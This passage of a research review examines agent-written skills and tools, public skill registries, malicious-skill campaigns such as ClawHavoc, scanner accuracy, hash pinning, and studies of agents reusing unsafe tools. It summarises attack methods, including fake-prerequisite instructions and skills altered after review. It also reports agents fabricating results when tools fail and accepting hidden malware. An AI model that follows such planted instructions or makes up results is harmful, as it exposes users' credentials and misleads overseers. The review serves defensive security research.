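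More testing raised the pass rate further on tasks chosen because Skill∞ had already substantially improved results on them. The pass rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% after one revision and 82.5% with a limit of eight revisions.

### Where the feedback comes from

The optimiser's starting instructions tell it to study the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, which an agent at work seldom has. One task asks the agent to export the parts of a 3D scene. All 60 individual parts passed the check, but the combined files failed. The optimiser compared the agent's method with the reference solution, found that the agent had grouped the parts wrongly and left out some of their positions, and added an export script that fixed both errors. With the revised skill, the agent passed all five trials on the test version.

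An accounts assistant with an unfamiliar supplier statement has no reference solution. It may be able to check that the amounts add up to the printed total, but not that the dates are right. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only work that software can score reliably. The curated skills also weren't refined through practice. SkillsBench required people to write them independently of the tasks' specifications, and nobody revised them against the training versions. Skill∞ therefore shows that a model with tests and answers can outdo people who had neither, but it doesn't show that models are better at writing skills in general.

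The source of the scores seems to matter more than the number of drafts. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the earlier system in the table, used the benchmark's own scores on the training tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 29.9% without skills and 43.6% with curated ones. In the first round, four agents tried different strategies, and the system wrote a skill from the differences between those that passed and those that failed. The pass rate with this skill was 48.2%. In the second round, fresh agents used the skill and the system repaired the faults they ran into, which raised the pass rate to 56.9%. Only the second round could show that agents were ignoring a sound skill, the same fault that Li and colleagues found in their audit.

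Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's skill-creator the same training material as SkillEvolver, but let other model sessions design the tests and grade the results. The skill-creator reached only 33.9%, about 23 points below SkillEvolver. The comparison favors SkillEvolver because, on 20 tasks that the agent already solved unaided, the researchers left SkillEvolver off and reused the earlier results, while agents using the skill-creator's skills passed just 45%. This could account for about 10 of those 23 points. Tao and colleagues found a gap of 6.5 points in their comparison.

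Liu and colleagues found something similar when a model revised skills without seeing the task. The model invented sample requests, tried each skill on them and judged the results itself. Claude's score rose by 1.9 points when the collection included curated skills and fell by 1.0 when it didn't. Rewriting skills for the actual task worked better, so a model's own judgement can be useful when it has relevant material and the actual task to work on, but the gains have been small without them.

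### One-shot writing in finance

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on finance tasks, which are closer to the accounts assistant's work. The tasks included building an investment portfolio, checking it against a client's rules and extracting figures from company filings. In the self-written condition, the agent had 12 turns to write one to three skill documents, load them and solve the task. Nobody tested the documents, and the agent couldn't carry them over to the next task.

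Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, agents' average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones. The gain of 0.005 from self-written skills is too small to distinguish from chance. Agents that wrote skills also used more tokens, an average of 63,606 per task compared with 38,783 for agents without skills. Agents with curated skills used a few thousand fewer tokens than those without skills.

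This time agents did load their skills, in 97.7% of runs, but the documents added little to what the model already knew. Bek and colleagues note that self-written skills might still help if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks, which the study did not try. FinSkillBench is therefore evidence against writing a skill for a single use. It does not contradict SkillEvolver or Skill∞, where the system used outside scores to identify which parts of a skill had failed.

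### How far this applies to executable tools

The curated packages in FinSkillBench contained Python programs as well as instructions, partly because a model building a portfolio has to pass on a table of 900 numbers. If it retypes them into a tool call, it may change the last digits and therefore the answer. The programs receive the table directly. Scores for the simplest kind of portfolio optimisation rose from 0.247 to 0.719 with the package. The package made no difference when the task was to extract standard figures from filings, which takes a lookup and simple arithmetic.

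The agents without skills also lacked the finance tools, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the programs and how much from the instructions. Bek and colleagues propose testing four groups of agents, given instructions only, tools only, both or neither. Agents in the self-written condition were asked only for documents, so that condition is a poor test of agents that write programs. A second experiment hints that ready-to-call tools matter a good deal. In Hermes Agent, which loaded the programs as ordinary functions, the gain from curated skills was 0.325, twice the gain in the main study, though the set of models was slightly different.

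Most public skills contain no program. Li and colleagues examined 767,430 of them and found that 59.9% consisted of a single file. If such skills don't improve results, that is stronger evidence against written advice than against tools. Agents also get faster feedback on code than on advice. A faulty program often stops with an error message, as CREATOR notes, whereas an agent can follow bad advice to the end without noticing. But the script that misread the 3D scan ran without an error, so the output of working code still needs to be checked.

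Some findings about skills should also apply to tools. An agent that overlooks a useful skill among five may also overlook a useful tool in search results, although a tool's short definition gives the agent less to read. The benefit of testing applies more clearly, since Amazon's pipeline also wrote more reliable tools when it could test them on past cases with known answers and rewrite them.

### When self-made tools are worth having

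Self-made tools look most worthwhile when the task will recur, no existing tool fits it well, and the result can be checked against something other than the model's own judgment. Parsing the supplier's yearly statement comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. If the accounts staff entered last year's figures by hand, the assistant can test its parser against them and use it again next year. A skill for deciding which discrepancies to raise with a supplier would be much harder to test, because the firm may have no record of the right answers.

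Whether a task will recur matters because testing is expensive. Skill∞ used about 8.7 million input tokens to improve one skill, though most were cached and so cost less. SkillEvolver cost $3.92 per task with Claude Opus 4.6. Either expense is easy to justify for a parser that a firm will use for years, but not for a single file. For a one-off job, the agent should usually just do the work, writing any script it needs but not a skill.

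The best results for self-written skills are weak evidence for letting agents use them without review. Skill∞ finishes a skill before the test begins, so a person could read and approve it before use, as Tao and colleagues recommend. A firm with recurring work could have a model write and test tools, review the ones that pass, and keep almost all of the benefit. Limiting agents to reviewed tools gives up more of the benefit when tasks are varied and hard to foresee, but the gains on such tasks, from Live-SWE-agent's scripts and from retrieved skills on Terminal-Bench, have mostly been in single digits.

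In *SkillBuffBench*, a study now under way, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to compare agents that have no skills, curated skills, or skills chosen automatically from an installed library. They will test 11 models in each of four harnesses, including Claude Fable 5.2, which is stronger than any model in the studies above. They will run every combination with and without memory of earlier successes, because an agent that remembers how it solved a task already has something like a self-written skill. They have not yet published results, and the first results will be weak evidence about other kinds of work because the study has only four tasks so far, in materials science and biology.

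Their design also has no group that writes its own tools. A decisive experiment would give the same agents a long series of related and unrelated tasks under the same total token budget, including the tokens they use to search for, write and test tools. One group would use a reviewed set, another would search a public registry, and a third would write tools and keep them. Some agents in the third group would get official scores on practice tasks, while others would get only the checks that a real workplace provides, such as a printed total or a colleague's correction. People maintaining the reviewed set should get the same feedback and chance to revise. If the agents that wrote their own tools still did best on the later tasks with only workplace checks, that would show that limiting agents to the reviewed set worsens their results.

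## Can review keep harmful tools away from agents?

Advocates of a reviewed tool set assume that someone can tell a harmful tool from a harmless one before an agent uses it. A firm that wants a skill for reconciling bank statements will usually start with a public registry, so how much checking the firm has to do depends on what the registry has already checked.

### What registries promise

In July 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Registry still described it as "quite permissive". Under their moderation policy, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they won't remove a server for being buggy, duplicating another one or having security vulnerabilities. If a programming mistake in a banking server lets strangers read a customer's transactions, the server can stay listed even after someone reports the fault. The maintainers also say they have little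 capacity for moderation and warn users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted but usually leave its description available to the subregistries that copy the list. Each subregistry then has to remove the entry itself. Model Context Protocol lists AI-based spam detection and reports from users among the measures it may add.

Skill marketplaces promise more, but they differ in what they control. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared three of them in March 2026. ClawHub stores the skills itself and checks them with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and with a scanner that uses a language model. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and applies more than 50 detection rules. Vercel's Skills.sh shows the verdicts of several outside scanners, but it doesn't require submissions and adds a skill when a user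 installs it with the marketplace's command-line tool. The command-line tools of both SkillsDirectory and Skills.sh download skills from GitHub, so neither marketplace fully controls the files its users receive.

### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

Studies of public skills report that anywhere from 0.16% to more than 90% are bad, largely because they count different things. A *vulnerable* skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, even if its author meant well, such as a script that contains the firm's email password. A *suspicious* skill matches a pattern that a scanner flags as a possible attack. For example, it may read the firm's bank access token, even though it needs the token to connect to the bank. A *malicious* skill does harm that its author intended, such as sending that token to a stranger.

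*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the often-quoted estimate that 26.1% of agent skills have at least one vulnerability. The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages and those whose repositories had disappeared. A rule-based scanner and a set of text filters picked out candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each one. Because repeated runs and reworded prompts changed some verdicts, the researchers put the true rate between 23% and 30%. On 200 skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of the system's positive verdicts were right, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

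Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, and they acknowledge that their system can't reliably tell these apart. In a smaller sample that they sorted by type, the most common pattern was a dependency without a fixed version, which they rate low severity. Only 5.2% of all the skills had a pattern they consider strong evidence of malicious intent, and they didn't run those skills to confirm it.

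Some of the same researchers did run skills in a follow-up, *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

1. Pattern matching, with GPT-5.2 reading the written instructions, picked out 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate several times in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file changes. In 762 cases, something happened that needed an explanation.
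3. Two researchers independently compared what each of the 762 skills did with what its documentation described. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16% of the skills in the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools for sensitive tasks, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

The true number is higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and their test missed some attacks among the skills they did run. They re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks. If the same share holds for all 4,130, the test missed about 80 attacks, which would raise the rate to 0.24%. In 93.2% of the re-examined skills, the code in question had not activated within the 60 seconds allowed, so the test could not show what it would do.

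Holzbauer and colleagues argue that scanners flag so many skills because they look at each one by itself. A skill that reads cloud passwords is less alarming when it belongs to a well-documented project for managing cloud servers. The team collected 238,180 skills and found that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of those they examined. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

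Holzbauer and colleagues then took skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged, and had a language model compare each skill with the rest of its GitHub project. Of the 2,887 flagged cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is not a share of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare. Two people checked 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small can't rule out that as many as 15% are harmful. The researchers also concede that an attacker could write a convincing project around a harmful skill.

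Other studies report a wider range of results. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict audit of 2,500 ClawHub skills, in which a single objection at the first stage can block a skill. More than 90% of the most popular skills failed. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) reports critical security issues and confirmed malicious payloads. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) gives figures from the security company ESET for the first half of the year. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills in seven registries. People confirmed 400 of them as malicious.

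| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2,500 | Failing a strict audit (popular skills only) | Over 90% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | A critical security issue | 13.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Suspicious | 2.8% |
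| Snyk | 3,984 | A confirmed malicious payload | At most 1.9% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Malicious | 0.3% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Flagged, then confirmed by a person | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour in a test | 0.16% |

The reported shares are smaller when the standard of proof is higher. The three counts of malicious skills in large collections are all roughly two to three per thousand. Snyk's higher figure comes from a small collection in early 2026 that included ClawHub, which was then under attack.

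### ClawHavoc

On February 1, 2026, the security company Koi discovered a coordinated campaign to plant malicious skills on ClawHub and named it ClawHavoc, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that the attackers had signed up as developers in late January and disguised their skills as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools. Anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish on ClawHub.

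Published counts of the malicious skills differ. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) first reported 341 among 2,857 skills, or 12%. By February 16, Koi had found 824, but their share had fallen below 8% because the registry had grown nearly fourfold, to more than 10,700 skills.

VPNCentral reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by February 5, with 677 from a single account. Koi gave a lower figure 11 days later, so the registry's growth can't explain the difference. One count may include packages that ClawHub had already removed, or several versions of the same skill. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March estimate from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That share would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, far fewer than Koi had scanned by mid-February, so the two numbers probably come from different dates.

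On February 2, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The attacks had little variety. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting work. In the follow-up by Liu, Chen and colleagues, one actor had produced 54.1% of the malicious skills. A few attackers can therefore change the share of malicious skills in a registry within days, so an average from another month or registry is a poor guide to the risk. An agent that installed 20 skills at random from Koi's first snapshot would have had a 92% chance of getting at least one malicious one. If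 0.16% of skills were malicious, the chance would be 3%.

### Malicious skills after ClawHub added scanning

ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, and blocking downloads of skills they flag as malicious. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, although all three advertise security checks.

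The most recent counts date from November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reports a count of more than 575 from the security company Acronis. This is lower than either of the larger ClawHavoc counts, but a total can't show whether a registry has become safer without the number of skills examined.

On November 26, the security company AIR reported a campaign that spread password-stealing software through fake copies of popular coding skills. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), AIR found the malicious files in 487 public repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of other repositories, so the 487 were not all separate attacks. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered them using a stolen GitHub token. Checking the publisher's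 identity would not have caught those 20, because the accounts were genuine.

One of the malicious skills was still listed on Skills.sh, where it had passed three independent audits. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reports that the campaign had been running since July.

### When a scanner flags harmless skills

A scanner can mistakenly flag a harmless skill or pass a harmful one. The software firm Workloft documented both errors in trials of SkillSpector, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA.

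*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a September 2026 run of SkillSpector on six skills that Workloft had written and 47 that came with the firm's tools. SkillSpector cleared Workloft's six but recommended against installing 15 of the 47. Almost all of those 15 were official plugins from the tools' vendors, including a skill for creating skills.

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a larger trial that followed in November. The trial used SkillSpector's fixed rules, without its optional language model, to scan 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. SkillSpector reported 276 problems of high or critical severity. Workloft read them all and found nothing malicious. Seven reports were accurate, including four about older skills that told the agent to read a file of credentials directly.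 The other 269 were false alarms, some from documentation and test files and others from skills that quoted an attacker's typical instructions to tell the agent to ignore them.

These 269 false alarms are 97.5% of the findings, but this figure doesn't show how SkillSpector would perform on a registry with real attacks. Workloft also planted ten malicious skills, and SkillSpector blocked nine. But the check refuses any skill with a high or critical finding, so it would refuse many harmless ones too. For its nightly scans, Workloft now sends an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed. This keeps the number of alerts manageable, but someone still has to read the new ones carefully.

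### When a scanner passes harmful skills

Ten planted skills are too few to show how often SkillSpector misses an attack. In September 2026, Ou and colleagues tested SkillSpector and their own detector, SkillLite, on three much larger collections of skills. SkillLite first gathers evidence from all of a skill's files. A small language model then infers the skill's purpose and judges whether it justifies what the files do.

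| Test collection | SkillSpector: harmless skills flagged | SkillSpector: malicious skills missed | SkillLite: harmless skills flagged | SkillLite: malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 20.7% | 52.2% | 5.1% | 13.2% |
| SkillTrustBench | 27.9% | 13.3% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 13.7% | 84.1% | 4.8% | 26.3% |

The SkillSpector figures are again for its fixed rules. The malicious skills in the last row are the 157 real ones that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and both scanners missed more of these than in the other collections. Adding a language model to SkillSpector barely helped, and it still missed 79.1% of them. But Ou and colleagues used the small GPT-4.1-nano, and a stronger model might have done better. They were also comparing their own system with its rivals, so an independent test would be useful.

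Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, which is the 0.16% rate. With the error rates in the last row, SkillLite would catch 118 malicious skills and miss 42. It would also flag about 4,790 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 42 would be real. The people who labelled skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues took 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that speed, checking all the alerts would take about 1,200 to 2,500 hours.

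A skill picked at random from this registry has about a 1 in 625 chance of being malicious. By the same arithmetic, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,260 if SkillLite passes the skill, but only to about 1 in 640 if SkillSpector's fixed rules pass it. An agent that installs whatever a scanner approves may therefore be little safer than one that ignores the scanner, depending on the scanner.

### Content that changes after review

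A scanner can't detect harmful content that doesn't exist yet. In June 2026, AIR demonstrated this with a harmless skill that referred to material on an outside website. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed that material. The new version only collected users' email addresses, but someone else could have used the same method to do damage.

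AIR, which sells security products, says that by its own count the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub and separates AIR's claims from what outsiders can confirm. The demonstration's point holds even if the 26,000 figure is wrong, because the same thing could happen to a skill with a single user.

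Real attackers have also changed skills after publication. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs found on Skills.sh in August. The attackers copied existing skills, waited until the copies had many installations, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, although one person can account for several. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills from circulation, but installed copies stayed on users' machines until the users deleted them. A firm that approves skills therefore also needs a way to remove an approved skill from every machine.

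A skill's owner can also change. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace entries pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over. The most popular skill had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to keep others from claiming them, and advised the marketplaces to distribute the files themselves. A new owner can't alter a marketplace's permanent copy of a version it has scanned.

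### Fixing a version by its hash

A firm can get much of the same protection by *pinning* a skill to the hash of the version it approved, so the installer rejects any altered copy. A release label such as `v2.0` gives less assurance, because the repository's owner can move it to different files.

The protection works only if the installer checks the hash. A firm can test this by changing one character in a harmless pinned skill and confirming that the installation fails.

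A working hash check should have protected a firm that had pinned one of the copied skills on Skills.sh while it was still harmless. It would not have helped against AIR's demonstration, where the harmful change happened on a website and the skill's own files stayed the same. A hash check also doesn't cover libraries that a skill downloads without a fixed version, the pattern Liu, Wang and colleagues found most often in their smaller sample.

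Pinning also stops fixes from being installed automatically. If a new version of the reconciliation skill fixes a security fault, the firm keeps the faulty version until somebody reviews the new one. The more skills a firm approves, the more of these reviews it has to do, and a firm that falls behind will run old code with known weaknesses.

### What a reviewer can establish

Review is most informative when a skill contains everything it uses. If the reconciliation skill is two pages of instructions and a short script with no network access, a reviewer can read all of it, run it on last year's statements and record its hash. The firm then knows who approved the skill, which files they saw and how those files behaved in the test. A scanner can show the reviewer where to look, as long as nobody treats a passing scan as approval.

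The reviewer still can't prove that the skill is harmless in every situation. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, some malicious skills did nothing wrong during the minute the researchers watched them. Guo and colleagues also warn that approved skills, like permitted tools, can do harm in combination. Even 50 approved skills form 1,225 pairs to check.

When a skill takes instructions from a website or sends data to a remote server, the reviewer sees only part of what will guide the agent. The firm could reject such skills, keep its own copy of the outside material, or knowingly rely on material it doesn't control. If it chooses the last option, it is also approving whoever controls the website or server for as long as the skill stays installed.

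## Do agents build and choose tools safely?

An agent's own judgment is the only check on a tool it has just written, unless it waits for someone to review the tool before running it. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested that judgment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (September 2025) by observing how agents reused tools they had written earlier and by offering agents attractive outside code with malware hidden in it. They call it *misevolution* when an agent's attempts to improve itself cause harm that its developers never intended.

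The paper's introduction reports that agents made and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases and failed to reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time. The 76% figure comes from the worst of eight models, and the 93% figure from the best of six.

### Tools that agents wrote and reused

Shao and colleagues modelled their agent on Alita, which saves the tools it writes as MCP servers. They prepared 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of known security weakness. In the first task of each pair, the agent received a harmless request that might lead it to write a tool. The second was a similar request in which a carelessly written tool could do damage.

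In one pair, the warm-up task was to write a function that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The agent wrote a tool that checks whether the site's name ends with the domain's name. For the domain `example.com`, this tool accepts `www.example.com`, but it also accepts `malicious_example.com`, which is a different site. In the follow-up task, the agent reused the tool on a list that included the malicious address and accepted that address. It could have avoided this by requiring either an exact match or an ending of `.example.com`, with the dot.

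Gemini 2.5 Pro judged from the record of each follow-up whether the agent had acted safely. If the agent had acted unsafely, Gemini also decided whether the saved tool was vulnerable or the agent had used a sound tool unsafely, for example by leaving out a security check.

| Model | Unsafe follow-ups | Vulnerable tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
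| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

Each model was tested on only 25 pairs, and the best and worst models are five cases apart, so the ranking means little. Almost half of the failures involved a tool with nothing wrong in its code, so a scanner that checks tools as the agent saves them would miss all of these.

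The verdicts seem fairly reliable. Doctoral students with expertise in AI safety judged the same 25 cases for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Their agreement with Gemini, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 and 0.82. Gemini's task was also easier than the agents', because the researchers showed it examples of the flaw to look for.

The instructions encouraged agents to make tools and didn't mention security. They offered a reward for helpful tools and an imaginary million dollars for a correct solution. The experiment shows that agents often write and use tools unsafely, but it doesn't show how much reusing tools adds to the problem, because it had no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for every request.

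### Outside code with hidden malware

For the test of outside code, Shao and colleagues took eight popular GitHub projects, including the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. They had a coding model insert malicious code that looked like it belonged in the projects' files, which produced 371 harmful samples. They then gave each of six models a project's text and asked it to package the project as an MCP tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model had noticed a security problem.

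The models rarely refused. Qwen3-235B refused 27 of the 371 samples (7.28%), Qwen2.5-72B refused 18, Gemini 2.5 Flash 10 and GPT-4o mini 8. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused one each.

However, the researchers had instructed the models to rely mainly on each project's README file and use the code only for reference, so the test measured whether a model would flag malicious code it had little reason to examine. When the researchers also told the models to refuse projects that seemed unsafe, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models could evidently recognise much of the malware when they looked for it. Qwen2.5-72B improved much less, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its weaker grasp of code.

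Even with the instruction, the two better models accepted almost a third of the harmful samples. Every sample was harmful, so the test can't show how often the instruction would make a model refuse harmless code.

For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before the agent saves it, then having a second model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. They did not test either step.

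### The same tests on later models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated both tests on 11 later models. Some researchers worked on both studies, so this was not an independent replication. Liu and colleagues also tried reminding the models that self-made tools, reused tools and downloaded code might all be unsafe. The table shows the ten models they tested with and without the reminder.

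| Model | Unsafe reuse | With reminder | Malicious code accepted | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 32% | 32% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 40% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 52% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 44% | 36% | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44% | 32% | 93.3% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 32% | 94.4% | 70.0% |
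| MiniMax-M2.1 | 52% | 48% | 82.1% | 65.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 52% | 44% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16% | 95.0% | 2.7% |

Without the reminder, the 11 models reused tools unsafely in 43% of cases on average, compared with 65.5% for the older models. Part of this improvement may come from a change in scoring. Liu and colleagues counted a failure only if the agent reused a saved tool and the outcome was unsafe, so an agent that ignored its saved tool and wrote equally unsafe new code would not count. They also report a failure rate of zero before agents could save tools, which is to be expected under this definition because there were no saved tools to reuse.

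With the reminder, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from accepting most of the projects with malicious code to accepting about 3% of them. The reminder made almost no difference to Kimi K2 or Seed-OSS-36B. Adding one takes almost no effort, so developers have little excuse for leaving it out, but they would have to test a model to find out whether the reminder works on it.

The reminder did less to reduce unsafe reuse. Across the ten models, the average fell only from 43% to 35%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve. This is possibly because malicious code is visible in the file, whereas the safety of reusing a tool depends on how it fits the new task. All of these models were available by the end of January 2026, so current ones may do better.

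### Safe for a poster, harmful for a financial report

Shao and colleagues wrote five more pairs of tasks to show how a tool can become harmful when the setting changes. One pair, about sharing files, could go as follows.

1. A user asks the agent to send the poster and agenda for a public technology event to everyone who has registered, using a public link.
2. The agent writes a tool, which might be called `share_files`. It uploads the files, creates a link that anyone can open and emails the link to a list of addresses. This is exactly what the user wanted, and the agent saves the tool.
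3. Later, a user asks the agent to share the draft of the company's quarterly financial report with the board. The agent searches its library and finds `share_files`, whose description fits the request well.
4. The agent calls the tool with the report and the board members' addresses. The emails go to the right people, but the confidential report is now at an address that anyone can open, including anyone who receives a forwarded copy of the email.

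The code has no bug, and the arguments are correct. A reviewer would have been right to approve the tool for event posters. The tool would be safer if its description stated that the link is public, or if it required the agent to say who may open the file. A firm could also prevent the leak by blocking public links for anything in its finance folder, whichever tool the agent used.

Agents running GPT-4.1 made similar mistakes in two of the other pairs. One agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in postal codes, ages and genders, which together can identify a patient. Another agent wrote a tool that makes one folder match another, deleting any file that exists only in the destination. It then chose the same tool to update a single settings file in a live system, which would have deleted all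 the other settings there. Shao and colleagues selected these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

### Why keeping tools raises the stakes

A flaw in a temporary script normally disappears with the script, but a flaw in a saved tool remains each time the agent reuses it. Suppose the accounts assistant does the same job every month, and one in three of the tools it writes has a security flaw, close to the 34.5% average above. If it writes a new script each month and the flaws are independent, it can expect about four flawed runs a year. If it writes one tool and keeps it, the average is still four, but there is a one-in-three chance that all twelve runs are flawed and a two-in-three chance that none are.

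Keeping the tool therefore doesn't raise the average number of flawed runs for that job, and one repair fixes every later run. But keeping it gives an attacker a year to find and exploit the same flaw, and other agents or users may use the tool for jobs its author never considered.

Saved experience may also affect how honestly agents report a tool's failure. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that required broken tools. Without memory, GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60.0% of the tasks and Qwen3-Coder-480B in 63.3%. With a store of plans from earlier tasks, the rates rose to 70.0% and 73.3%. The increase is only three tasks for each model, so the high rates without memory are the more solid finding. An agent that makes up a result may save the broken tool without anyone learning that it doesn't work.

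### The capability ratchet

A saved tool also tends to stay if it is useful. In June 2026, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, called this a *capability ratchet*, because the agent keeps gaining abilities and almost never gives one up. They write the growth of the tool library as

*T*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*T*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

where *T*ₜ is the current library, *τ*ₜ is the record of what the agent did, and *r*ₜ is the feedback on the result. The function Φ covers creating, selecting, refining and reusing tools.

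Lin and colleagues describe several ways that building and choosing tools can make an agent more dangerous. An agent may adopt a harmful outside tool and keep it because it also does something useful. If the system rewards only speed and success, it may favor faster tools over ones that carry out safety checks. Harmless tools can also become harmful in combination, and the combinations get harder to test as the tool library grows.

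These arguments are plausible, but Lin and colleagues mostly support them by reasoning and by citing other work, sometimes loosely. For example, they cite Shao and colleagues for the claim that agents reject "externally flagged" tools in only 7% of cases, but nobody had flagged the code in that test. The same model refused 69% of the samples once its instructions mentioned safety.

### Is it irreversible?

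Lin and colleagues call the ratchet "effectively irreversible", but this doesn't follow from their equation, because the library grows without limit only if Φ never deletes anything. UCT's clean-up step, for instance, removes tools that agents rarely use or that often fail. Such pruning can keep a library small while leaving its most dangerous tools in place. `share_files` would survive it, because agents would use the tool often and it would never return an error.

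Discarding tools after each problem, as Live-SWE-agent does, is a better way to stop flaws from accumulating, because a flaw recurs only if the model makes the same mistake again. Saving old versions, as Amazon's pipeline does, is a compromise between keeping tools and discarding them. Shao and colleagues recommend that every self-improving agent have a tested way to return to a version known to be safe and a permanent log of each change it makes to itself. Without the log, the people restoring the system may not know when the flaw appeared. If the first version already had the flaw, as with the domain checker, there is no safe version to restore, and somebody has to repair or delete the tool.

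None of these methods can undo what a tool has already done. Deleting `share_files` doesn't retrieve a financial report that a stranger has downloaded. "Irreversible" fairly describes that kind of harm and a library that nobody maintains, but not every system that keeps tools.

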